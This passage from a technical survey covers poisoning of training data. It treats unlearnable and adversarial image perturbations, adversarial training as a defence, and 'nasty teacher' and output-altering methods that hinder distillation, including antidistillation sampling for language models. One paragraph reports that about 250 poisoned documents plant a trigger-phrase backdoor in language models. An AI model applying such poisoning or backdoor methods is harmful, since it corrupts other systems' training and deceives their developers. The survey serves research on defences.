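$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

One method trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the perturbations to lower that network's loss, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors on the perturbed pictures. Because the perturbations develop alongside the network, they give it an easy way to classify the pictures before it has learned much about the objects.

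On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a separate perturbation for each training image reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%. One shared perturbation for each class reduced it to 16.42%. Both results are above the 10% expected from random guessing, whereas the adversarial poisons reduce accuracy below that level. This fits the idea that these perturbations prevent learning, while the adversarial poisons teach a false rule.

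The "nothing to learn" explanation may be incomplete. Tao and colleagues gave each class its own random pattern, without optimising it for any network, and a ResNet-18 then reached only 10.12% accuracy. It apparently relied on the pattern alone, although the pictures still contained everything needed to recognise the objects. A pattern that identifies the class gives the network a simple way to classify every training picture correctly, but clean pictures don't contain that pattern. Huang and colleagues accept this explanation for patterns shared by a whole class, but think that perturbations made for individual pictures work differently because they have no obvious link to the label.

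Joint training seems to matter. When Tao and colleagues computed helpful perturbations against a network that had already finished training, accuracy was still 61.35%. Harmful perturbations computed against the same network, aimed at a fixed wrong class, lowered accuracy to 15.70%.

Huang and colleagues report that individual perturbations that increase the loss do not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues found the opposite. Huang and colleagues used 20 attack steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also allowed for the random crops and flips applied to images during training. However, Fowl and colleagues report that many settings of the attack make effective poisons, so the number of steps may not account for the whole difference. Tao and colleagues also found such perturbations harmful, so the evidence favours Fowl and colleagues.

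### A modest share of clean data removes the damage

In the experiments so far, the poisoner has altered every training image. The effect nearly disappears if the learner also has clean images, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies for a ResNet-18 show.

| Share of clean pictures | Clean part alone | With adversarial poisons added | Clean part alone | With unlearnable pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
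| 0% | – | 6.25% | – | 19.93% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 93.75% | 94.38% |

The first pair of results comes from Fowl and colleagues and the second from Huang and colleagues, who used a different training recipe. With 20% clean data, adding 40,000 adversarial poisons to 10,000 clean pictures changed accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. With 10% clean data, adding poisons raised accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%.

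A likely reason is that the clean pictures contradict the false rule. A network that takes faint cat patterns to mean "dog" will misclassify the clean cats in its training set, and training will correct it. The visible features agree with the labels in both parts of the data.

Whether this counts as failure depends on what the poisoner wants. A social-media firm that only wants to stop scrapers from benefiting from its pictures has succeeded even at 20%. But if the firm wants to spoil the scraper's model, one old collection of clean pictures can defeat the attempt.

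Perturbations can work even when they cover only part of a dataset. Huang and colleagues perturbed only the pictures of birds in CIFAR-10. A network trained on the result failed to recognise most clean birds but classified the other nine classes normally. In a test with faces, they perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a training set that also contained clean photographs of 10,525 others. Recognition accuracy was 16% for the 50 and 86% for the rest. The class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy for the 50 to 8%. These 50 made up less than 0.5% of the people in the training set, but the set contained no clean photographs of them that could correct the error.

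This protection did not extend to judging whether two clean photographs showed the same person. The network still did this well for the 50 people, because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces. Its performance fell to roughly chance level only when Huang and colleagues perturbed the entire training set.

### Poisons aimed at one behaviour

A poisoner who wants to cause one particular error needs to alter far less of the training data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that made networks trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassify chosen test images by altering only a small share of the training set.

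*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more training data makes it harder to plant a backdoor in a language model. The experiments pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

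This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results, where 80% of the data could be poisoned without harm. General accuracy depends on patterns that appear in every clean picture, so each clean picture helps undo the damage. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the phrase. The protected faces are a milder version of the trigger phrase case.

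Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is one of the simplest behaviours to plant, so the experiment is weaker evidence about subtler ones. The experiment is still a good reason to count poisoned documents as well as calculate their percentage, because someone who publishes text online can write 250 documents but could not realistically control even 1% of a large model's training data.

### What adversarial training guarantees on poisoned data

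Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training limits the damage from small perturbations of the training inputs. Let $x_i$ be a clean picture and $x_i'$ the poisoned version, no more than $\epsilon$ away. The clean picture then lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one, so it is among the pictures that an adversarial trainer with the same budget considers. For any weights $\theta$,

$$L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_i'+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

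Averaging over the data gives the theorem that the loss on clean data cannot exceed the adversarial loss on poisoned data. Adversarial training is designed to reduce that adversarial loss, and the learner doesn't need to know which pictures the poisoner altered, or how.

The bound requires the learner's budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's. It also assumes correct labels, because the same $y_i$ appears on both sides. It is useful only if training reaches a low adversarial loss. In practice, the learner can only approximate the worst perturbation, and the result may not carry over to new pictures.

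Experiments agree with the theorem. The table gives clean CIFAR-10 accuracies for a ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255 for both poisoner and learner. The last row is for an older attack that trains a second network to generate the perturbations.

| Perturbation of the training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
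| Towards the correct class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One shared pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One shared pattern per class, towards the correct class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |
| Perturbations from a trained generator | 15.76% | 82.84% |

Adversarial training made all six poisons almost harmless, compared with adversarial training on clean data. Training with random noise of the same size did not help. In the simple model with 40,000 weak values, the best robust linear classifier uses only the strong value. It reaches 84% accuracy on clean inputs, compared with 9% after ordinary training.

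Fowl and colleagues found the same for their own class-targeted poisons, where adversarial training raised accuracy from 7.25% to 83.01%. None of the other six defences they tried raised it above 25%. They point out that adversarial training also requires extra computation and itself lowers accuracy. On ImageNet without any poison, it reduces the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, from 76.13% to 47.91%.

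This drawback may be smaller than it looks. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) tested smaller perturbation limits during training against poisons of 8/255. The last column of the table gives results for the poison introduced in that paper.

| Training budget | Clean data | Class-targeted adversarial poisons | Unlearnable pictures | Robust unlearnable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
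| 0 | 94.66% | 22.51% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 92.16% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 90.53% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.02% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

Against adversarial poisons, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 recovered 92.16% accuracy, only two and a half percentage points below ordinary training on clean data. The theorem does not guarantee this result, since the learner's budget is an eighth of the poisoner's. The poisons in this test were weaker than those of Fowl and colleagues, which left an undefended network at 7.25% accuracy, so stronger poisons might require a larger budget. Still, the patterns that make these poisons work appear fragile enough that very mild adversarial training removes their effect. Unlearnable pictures needed a budget of 3/255 or 4/255.

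### Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

The last column comes from a poison that anticipates the defence. Fu and colleagues add a third level to the problem of Huang and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta_u\|\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|\delta_a\|\le\rho_a} L\big(f(x+\delta_u+\delta_a;\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the poison and $\delta_a$ is the change that an adversarial trainer would add later. The poison is designed to keep the loss low even after that change, which leaves the trainer little to learn. In the main experiments, $\rho_u$ was 8/255 and $\rho_a$ was up to 4/255. The poison also had to work after random crops and flips. Without this precaution, a learner with an adversarial training budget of 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy, as high as if it had trained on clean data.

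With the precaution, the same learner reached only 48.16%. This is consistent with the bound, because the training budget was half the size of the poison. If the learner's budget were at least 8/255, the perturbations allowed in training would include one that cancels the poison completely, so the loss could not be lower than on the clean picture. Fu and colleagues derive this limit and recommend that $\rho_u$ be larger than $\rho_a$. A learner that trains at 8/255 should therefore get back to roughly the 85% in the table of Tao and colleagues, and the poisoner could then respond only with larger and more visible changes.

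The poison also barely affected DenseNet-121, a network with densely connected layers, which reached 81.48% accuracy compared with 83.27% on clean data. It failed again when a fifth of the pictures were clean and the learner used a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was then 88.09%, compared with 79.41% from training on the clean pictures alone, so the "protected" pictures were still useful to the company training on them.

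In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose perturbations that provably increase the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data. This error is above zero when classes overlap. They report that the method remains effective when the learner mixes in clean pictures. Raising the Bayes error on the perturbed pictures is a stronger basis for protection than a method that works on only one kind of network. It does not limit how accurate a learner can be on clean test pictures if it has enough clean training data, because those pictures have their original, lower Bayes error.

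### Backdoors and changed labels

Tao and colleagues' bound covers only poisons that fit inside the learner's perturbation budget, and a typical backdoor does not fit. For example, a change of 8/255 cannot remove a white patch. The poisoner often changes the label as well.

Adversarial training may strengthen backdoors, as it did in experiments that Tao and colleagues cite. A plausible reason is that it teaches a network to ignore weak patterns and rely on strong ones. A bright patch that always appears with the same label is a very strong pattern, and the network has fewer others to use once it ignores the fragile ones. But adversarial training can cancel a faint trigger spread over the whole picture if the perturbation budget exceeds the trigger's size.

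Developers can adapt adversarial training to the kind of attack they expect. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping and colleagues, 2021) creates new poisons throughout training and adds them to the training batches in place of ordinary evasion attacks. The paper reports that this protects against targeted poisons and backdoors.

Adversarial training against evasion therefore also protects against poisoning when both attackers make the same kind of change. It does not protect against a false label or a teacher's altered answer, because it trains the model on whatever label or answer is supplied.

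## Experiments with image classifiers built to mislead their students

In distillation, a teacher's owner can mislead the student without altering any images. Owners usually do this to stop competitors from copying their model while still giving ordinary users correct answers. This is possible to some extent with image classifiers that output a probability for each class, because the owner can change the other probabilities while keeping the top class the same.

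### What soft labels add to the right answer

Suppose two teachers classify the same picture of a dog. The first assigns probabilities of 0.90 to dog, 0.08 to cat and 0.02 to truck, and the second swaps the values for cat and truck. Both are right, and both have a loss of 0.11 on the true label, because that loss depends only on the probability of the correct class.

A student currently gives the picture 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With the usual loss, a gradient step changes each score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability:

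| Target | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | +0.30 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Second teacher | +0.30 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| True label | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

At this stage the three targets have similar effects. But once the student's scores reach 0.90 for dog and 0.05 each for cat and truck, neither teacher changes the dog score any further. The first teacher then raises the cat score and lowers the truck score by 0.03 each, and the second does the opposite.

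The first teacher's answer is useful because dogs look more like cats than like trucks, so the student can use some of the same patterns for both animals. The second teacher's answer rewards the student for finding something truck-like in a dog. One such answer does little harm, but a training set full of them can shape what the student learns.

Distillation often gives the wrong classes more weight by raising the temperature, as defensive distillation does. At a temperature of 4, the first teacher's probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the two wrong classes together hold almost half of the total.

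### The nasty teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained what they call a nasty teacher to be accurate but harmful to imitate. They first trained an ordinary network and froze it. They then trained a second network, usually of the same design, with the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)-\omega\,\tau^2 D\big(p_\tau(x;\theta),\,p_\tau^{A}(x)\big)\Big].$$

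Here $p_\tau$ is the new network's list of probabilities at temperature $\tau$, $p_\tau^{A}$ is the frozen network's list, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses. The first term keeps the correct class the most probable. The second rewards the new network for giving probabilities unlike the frozen network's. If the first teacher in the dog example were the frozen network, the second teacher would do equally well on the first term and better on the second. The constant $\omega$ was between 0.004 and 0.01. Larger values harm students more but also reduce the teacher's accuracy more.

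The students trained on the same pictures as the teacher, with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's probabilities and 0.1 on the true labels. Ma and colleagues used three teacher designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29) and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes. The students included MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, two designs for devices with little computing power. These are the students' accuracies on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 teacher:

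| Student | Trained alone | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% | −2.63 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% | −6.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% | −65.67 |

The nasty teacher's own accuracy was 77.42%, 0.02 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18. The drop was larger for other models and datasets, reaching 2.60 points for ResNeXt-29 on Tiny-ImageNet.

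The damage to students also varied between datasets. With ResNet-18 teachers, students lost 1.72 to 4.27 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.00 to 49.90 points on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be because more classes leave more room for false resemblances, but the experiments also used a higher temperature on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Damage also occurred when the student was larger than its teacher. A ResNet-50 that learned from a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 ended 3.84 points below one trained alone.

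Ma and colleagues plotted the nasty teacher's softened probabilities and found several peaks where an ordinary network has one. A single picture might get high values for both "bird" and "dog". The network's internal features still separated the classes well, so the special training seems to have changed mainly the last layer.

### Why the damage varies so much

A student that matched the nasty ResNet-18 perfectly would be 77.42% accurate, because the teacher's top answer is right that often. The harm to students must therefore come from imperfect imitation. Suppose the teacher's softened output gives dog 0.40 and truck 0.38. A student that misses each value by 0.02 may rank truck first, but an error of that size would not change the top answer if the teacher had given dog 0.90.

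Ma and colleagues suggest that small networks are harmed most because they depend more on the teacher's guidance. That fits the table above but not some later results. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with a plain convolutional network that reached only 58.38% accuracy when trained alone, well below MobileNetV2. With a nasty ResNet-18 as its teacher it reached 58.62%, so it missed the benefit of an ordinary teacher but was not harmed. MobileNetV2's accuracy again collapsed, from 68.90% to 3.15%.

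MobileNetV2's accuracy does not always collapse when it learns from a nasty teacher. On CIFAR-10, Jandial and colleagues measured 31.73% accuracy for a MobileNetV2 taught by a nasty ResNet-18. *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, by Kundu, Sun and colleagues, had reported 88.13% for the same pair in 2021, only two points below a MobileNetV2 trained alone. Both teams made the nasty teacher with the same temperature and $\omega$.

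The student's temperature is a likely reason for the difference. Jandial and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 at a temperature of 20 and the plain network at 4, while Kundu and colleagues used 4 on CIFAR-10. The standard distillation loss includes a factor of $\tau^2$, which makes the update on each score proportional to

$$\tau\,(t_i-p_i),$$

where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student. With an ordinary teacher, a high temperature brings $t_i$ and $p_i$ close together, so the updates stay moderate. If a nasty teacher's peaks survive the softening, the gap stays wide, and the updates can be up to five times larger at 20 than at 4. Ma and colleagues also found that higher temperatures generally did more damage.

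Temperature cannot explain everything, since the ResNet-18 student lost only 2.63 points at a temperature of 20. The plain network also used a different optimiser. But an accuracy of about 3% on a hundred classes looks more like failed training than the result of learning a false rule. The loss of 65.67 points is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a student would lose to a nasty teacher if its trainer noticed the failure and changed a setting.

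### Altering predictions before returning them

Earlier defences against copying left the model alone and changed its predictions before returning them. In these studies, a copier sends many pictures to an online classifier and trains a network on the answers. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, limited how far each answer may move:

$$\|\tilde y-y\|_1=\sum_i|\tilde y_i-y_i|\le\epsilon.$$

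Here $y$ is the original list of probabilities and $\tilde y$ is the altered one. Two lists can differ by at most 2, and the two dog answers above differ by 0.12. The method searches within the limit for the answer whose training gradient makes the largest angle with the gradient of the original answer. The operator does not know the copier's weights, so the method computes gradients on a stand-in network with random weights and relies on the effect carrying over to the copier's network.

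The search tries each class to find the most harmful one, then moves the answer towards that class until the change reaches the limit. If the most harmful class for the first teacher's dog picture is "truck", a search with a limit of 0.5 changes 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to about 0.67, 0.06 and 0.27, so "dog" still ranks first. A limit of 1 would give 0.44, 0.04 and 0.52, and an honest user would get the wrong answer.

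Orekondy and colleagues protected six classifiers by altering the answers they gave to copiers, who could send 50,000 queries. On MNIST, the strongest copying method produced a network with 99.1% accuracy when trained on unaltered answers and 69.8% when trained on altered ones, while the protected classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On photographs of 200 kinds of birds, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the protected classifier lost about two points.

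On CIFAR-10, with a limit just under 1 and full knowledge of the copier's weights, the alterations turned the gradient by an average of 24.9 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.91, so a small step along the altered gradient makes about nine tenths as much progress as an equally long step along the original one. The copy still learns, but more slowly. The average angle exceeded 90 degrees, beyond which a small step would reverse progress, only at the maximum limit of 2.

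Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, compare these altered predictions with adversarial examples. An adversarial example disturbs the forward pass, in which a network computes its answer, while an altered prediction disturbs the backward pass, in which training computes the gradient. The paper's own method pushes the copier's gradient in a direction the operator chooses, which can plant a hidden watermark in the copy. The best alteration is simple to find. It moves up to $\epsilon/2$ of the probability from the classes that help the operator least to the one that helps most.

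The researchers also re-tested earlier defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier, against a copier who queried it with ImageNet photographs. When the defence could change each answer by at most 0.5, the copy's error rate was 9.5% under prediction poisoning and 9.3% under random noise. When the operator accepted five extra percentage points of error in the service itself, the copy's error rates were 22.6% and 10.6%. Carefully chosen alterations therefore harmed the copy much more than random ones, but only when the service also gave its users noticeably worse answers.

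In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) observed that people copying a model often lack suitable pictures and query it with unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of cats sent to a classifier of dog breeds. Their system treats a picture as unfamiliar if the model's top probability falls below a threshold. For unfamiliar pictures, it answers mostly from a second network, trained to give the correct class a low probability. Instead of limiting how far each answer can be altered, they required accuracy on familiar pictures to stay above a chosen level.

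For a classifier of 17 kinds of flowers, this defence reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. In both cases the service was about 91% accurate, down from 98.2% without a defence. The advantage depends on the copier having no suitable pictures, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a real copier may have some. An honest user with an unusual picture of a flower may also receive a deliberately wrong answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that neither their defence nor prediction poisoning suits users who rely on the model's stated confidence.

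### Students that limit the teacher's influence

Kundu and colleagues designed what they call a skeptical student. They attached a small extra classifier to a middle layer of the student and used the teacher's probabilities as targets only there, while the final classifier learned from the true labels. A second extra classifier inside the network learned from the final classifier's outputs, and the trainer can remove it after training.

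On CIFAR-100, with a nasty ResNet-18 as the teacher, making the students skeptical raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 7.13% to 66.62% and a ResNet-18 student's from 75.00% to 77.33%. The skeptical students avoided most of the harm but gained nothing from the teacher, since the same two networks reached 69.24% and 77.55% when trained alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a skeptical ResNet-18 beat training alone by 2.7 points, but learning from its own final answers may explain that gain.

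Jandial and colleagues tried to recover useful information from the nasty teacher's outputs. Their first method raises the teacher's temperature, often to 50 or more, so that the false peaks stand out less and the other classes become visible. It then mixes in the true label to restore a clear peak at the correct class. The second method trains a series of new networks with the nasty objective, each to differ from the one before it, and averages their outputs. The networks have false peaks at different classes, so averaging partly cancels these peaks while preserving real resemblances between classes. On CIFAR-100, the average had a divergence of 5.84 from the original ResNet-18, compared with 14.64 for the nasty teacher.

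Their accuracies on CIFAR-100, again with a nasty ResNet-18, were:

| Student | Trained alone | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Skeptical student | High temperature | Averaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 58.38% | 62.35% | 58.62% | 58.38% | 61.21% | 61.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 66.89% | 71.01% | 71.06% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 70.00% | 74.04% | 75.23% |

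Both new methods beat training without a teacher, and they recover from half to slightly more than all of the benefit of an ordinary teacher. The comparison somewhat favours them, because Jandial and colleagues tried up to 144 combinations of settings for each new method but used one fixed combination for the students in the "nasty teacher" column.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the teacher. At a very high temperature, the teacher's output probabilities are nearly equal across classes, so mixing them with the true label resembles label smoothing, a common training method that moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others. The comparison does not include a student trained with label smoothing alone. The averaging method requires labelled data to train several networks of the teacher's size, and those networks are already about as accurate as the teacher.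 A copier with those resources could train an ordinary ResNet-18 and distil from that instead.

Tests are more informative when the copier has less to work with. Without the true labels, the high-temperature method raised ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.41% to 74.17%. A copier without any real pictures can train a generator to produce images that the teacher classifies confidently. With these images, the high-temperature method raised ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.04% to 76.29%, but MobileNetV2 reached only 52.96%, up from 41.79%. A copier with no data cannot train a model without the teacher, so a nasty teacher is a greater obstacle in this case.

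Jandial and colleagues also proposed a stronger defence, which releases one of the networks from their series because it has more false peaks. On CIFAR-10, a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 73.23% accuracy under this defence, compared with 79.73% under the original nasty teacher. The released network was 92.99% accurate, compared with 95.09% for an ordinary one. The students imitated the teacher in the standard way, so the result does not show how well the stronger defence would work against the recovery methods from the same paper.

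### What a student loses by ignoring soft labels

A student with true labels can ignore the teacher and lose only the gain from distillation, which is small compared with the damage a nasty teacher can do. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the teacher, that gain was 0.21 to 1.11 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.59 to 3.99 points on CIFAR-100.

A copier without labels can discard everything except the teacher's top answer for each picture. Orekondy and colleagues found that this lowered the copy's accuracy by only about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, even when the teacher returned unaltered probabilities, but by up to 23.4 points on the 200 kinds of birds. The top answer is probably least informative when there are many classes and the copier's pictures belong to none of them. For a photograph of a chair, a bird classifier's full list of probabilities at least shows which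 birds it rates as most similar.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of prediction poisoning that never changes the top answer. In the best case, a copier who discarded the probabilities and trained only on the top answers got a copy as accurate as one made from an undefended model. Against the same tactic, the version that may change top answers still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10. An owner who leaves every top answer unchanged can therefore spoil the extra information in the probabilities but cannot prevent copying from the top answers, and stronger protection requires giving some users wrong answers.

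### Why robustness to altered inputs does not help

A nasty teacher, unlike an adversarial example, involves no altered pictures, and it classifies images almost as accurately as an ordinary network would. The failure appears only in a student model, once it has been trained, and can carry over to another model taught by that student. Kundu and colleagues distilled a nasty ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, then used that student to teach a second ResNet-18. The first student reached 72.47% accuracy and the second 70.99%, compared with 77.55% for a ResNet-18 trained alone.

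Adversarial training can make the student robust to input perturbations, but it doesn't correct misleading answers from the teacher, because the student still learns whatever answer the teacher supplies. If the teacher gives a dog picture a truck probability of 0.08, the student learns that false resemblance for every version of the picture within the perturbation budget. The bound that Tao and colleagues proved would then guarantee only that the student agrees with the altered answer.

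A more useful check is to train a second network without the teacher and compare it with the student on labelled pictures that neither has seen. This would immediately reveal the general loss of accuracy found in these experiments. A loss confined to a few classes would not prove that anyone had tampered with the teacher. *Teach Less, Learn More* reports that students of ordinary teachers also become less accurate on some classes, even when distillation improves their overall accuracy.

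## Experiments with language models whose answers are altered to hinder students

Many providers of commercial language models no longer return probabilities, so anyone copying a model sees only its text, and an owner who wants to hinder them has to alter that text. The reasoning trace is often the part most worth copying. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in arithmetic. It reached 3.43% accuracy after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning traces from three commercial models. The owner has some freedom to alter a trace because many different wordings lead to the same final answer. A student model learns from every word of the trace, including odd wording that a user who only wants the answer may tolerate.

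### A harm score for every token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) adjust these probabilities before the draw to favour tokens that would make a student worse at a chosen task.

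Like prediction poisoning, the method uses a stand-in for the copier's unknown model, here called the proxy. Write $\theta_P$ for the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ for its loss on the task that the owner wants to protect, such as a large collection of solved maths problems. Suppose the teacher has written the text $c$ and might continue with token $v$. A student that trains on this continuation takes a small step, of size $\eta$, towards weights that make $v$ more probable after $c$:

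$$\theta_P^{+}=\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla\log p(v\mid c;\theta_P).$$

The step has harmed the student if its loss on the maths problems goes up, meaning $\ell(\theta_P^{+})-\ell(\theta_P)$ is positive. Measuring this directly would require a separate gradient and a separate run through the maths problems for each token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the owner would have to do this 100,000 times to choose one token.

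### Why two forward passes are enough

For a very small step, the change in loss divided by $\eta$ is the dot product of two gradients:

$$h(v)=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla\log p(v\mid c;\theta_P).$$

The first gradient depends on neither the token nor the text, so the owner can compute it once in advance and store it as $g$. The owner then doesn't have to run through the maths problems repeatedly, but still has to compute one gradient per token.

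The remaining saving comes from the symmetry of the dot product. It measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move in the direction that favours $v$. It equally measures how fast the log-probability of $v$ rises as the weights move along $g$, and this can be estimated by comparing two sets of weights:

$$h(v)\approx\frac{\log p(v\mid c;\theta_P+\varepsilon g)-\log p(v\mid c;\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}.$$

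Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, not a perturbation budget. A single forward pass gives the probabilities of all tokens, so one pass through the proxy and one through a copy with slightly shifted weights are enough to score the entire vocabulary. Shifting the weights along $g$ raises the loss, so the copy is slightly worse at maths than the proxy. A token gets a positive score if the copy assigns it a higher probability than the proxy does.

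Savani and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-4}$. In a check on GPT-2 Large, an older model, rounding erased the difference when $\varepsilon$ was much smaller, and the estimate was crude when $\varepsilon$ was much larger.

The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, then draws its next token from the adjusted distribution

$$\tilde p(v)\propto\exp\Big(\tfrac1\tau\log p(v\mid c;\theta_T)+\lambda\,h(v)\Big),$$

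where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the harm score gets.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a token whose probability is 0.300 in the proxy and 0.297 in the worse copy has a score of about −1, because the logarithm of its probability falls by about 0.01. A second token, whose probability rises from 0.200 to 0.202, scores about +1. If the teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then at temperature 1 with $\lambda=0.5$ the sampler multiplies 0.6 by $e^{-0.5}$ and 0.4 by $e^{0.5}$. The results are 0.364 and 0.659, or about 0.36 and 0.64 after rescaling to add up to 1, so the second, more harmful token becomes the more likely one.

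If the teacher had given the first token a probability of 99%, the probability of the second would have risen only from 1% to 2.7%. The method therefore changes the text most where no token is much more likely than the others, which helps to keep the arithmetic right. But in a passage of 500 tokens like this one, the expected number of unlikely tokens would rise from 5 to about 13, and any of them could spoil the calculation.

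Antidistillation sampling approximately solves the poisoner's two-level problem by treating the whole of training as one step on one token. A real student takes hundreds of steps on batches of text and starts from different weights from those assumed in the derivation. The derivation therefore cannot establish that the method harms real students, so the evidence has to come from training them.

### What the teacher and the student lose

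Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, as the teacher. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family. The tasks were GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For comparison, they made the teacher's text less useful more crudely by raising the temperature until its choice of words became erratic.

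On both tasks, when the teacher was equally accurate, students learned less from text produced by antidistillation sampling than from text sampled at a high temperature. With a strong enough setting, training on the traces left the student less accurate than before, while the teacher still solved about 70% of the GSM8K problems. Raising the temperature harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

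A teacher with 70% accuracy is still a much worse product than the unaltered model, which Allouah and colleagues measured at 87%. The share of wrong answers would more than double, from 13% to 30%.

The published sample traces also get stranger as the alteration gets stronger. At a teacher accuracy of 82%, one trace reads almost normally, except for a stray remark calling the girl in the problem stingy. At 71%, another opens with unrelated words and a refusal to help, then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, a third is mostly fragments in several languages but also reaches the right answer.

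### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its traces

An owner can also build the alteration into the teacher. In 2025 Pingzhi Li and colleagues proposed Defensive Output Generation, or DOGe, which retrains only the teacher's last layer, with a loss that rewards accurate answers and penalises text from which proxy students learn well. The idea is similar to nasty teachers for images. After retraining, the teacher can write answers without using a proxy.

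In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to DOGe. The traces can change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words, which makes them hard for users to follow. Retraining on a few benchmarks may also make the model forget other skills. This second objection rests on studies of retraining in general, because they did not test DOGe against their own method.

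Trace rewriting edits the teacher model's reasoning traces after the teacher has generated them. Xinhang Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite traces to make them less useful for training, and also tried changing individual tokens to raise a proxy model's loss. Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to remove the remarks that a reasoning model addresses to itself. Such editing can leave the final answer unchanged, but it may make the explanation worse. Allouah and colleagues found that one rewriting defence could considerably reduce the quality of the traces.

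Summaries, which several providers show instead of the full trace, are a milder form of rewriting. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, students still gained a good deal from commercial models' summaries, though less than from full traces.

### Deleting sentences that guide the reasoning

A copier who can recognise damaged traces can discard them or ask again. Hartman and colleagues found that about 59% of an average trace from antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content, which is easy to notice. They therefore looked for a less noticeable alteration and chose to delete whole sentences.

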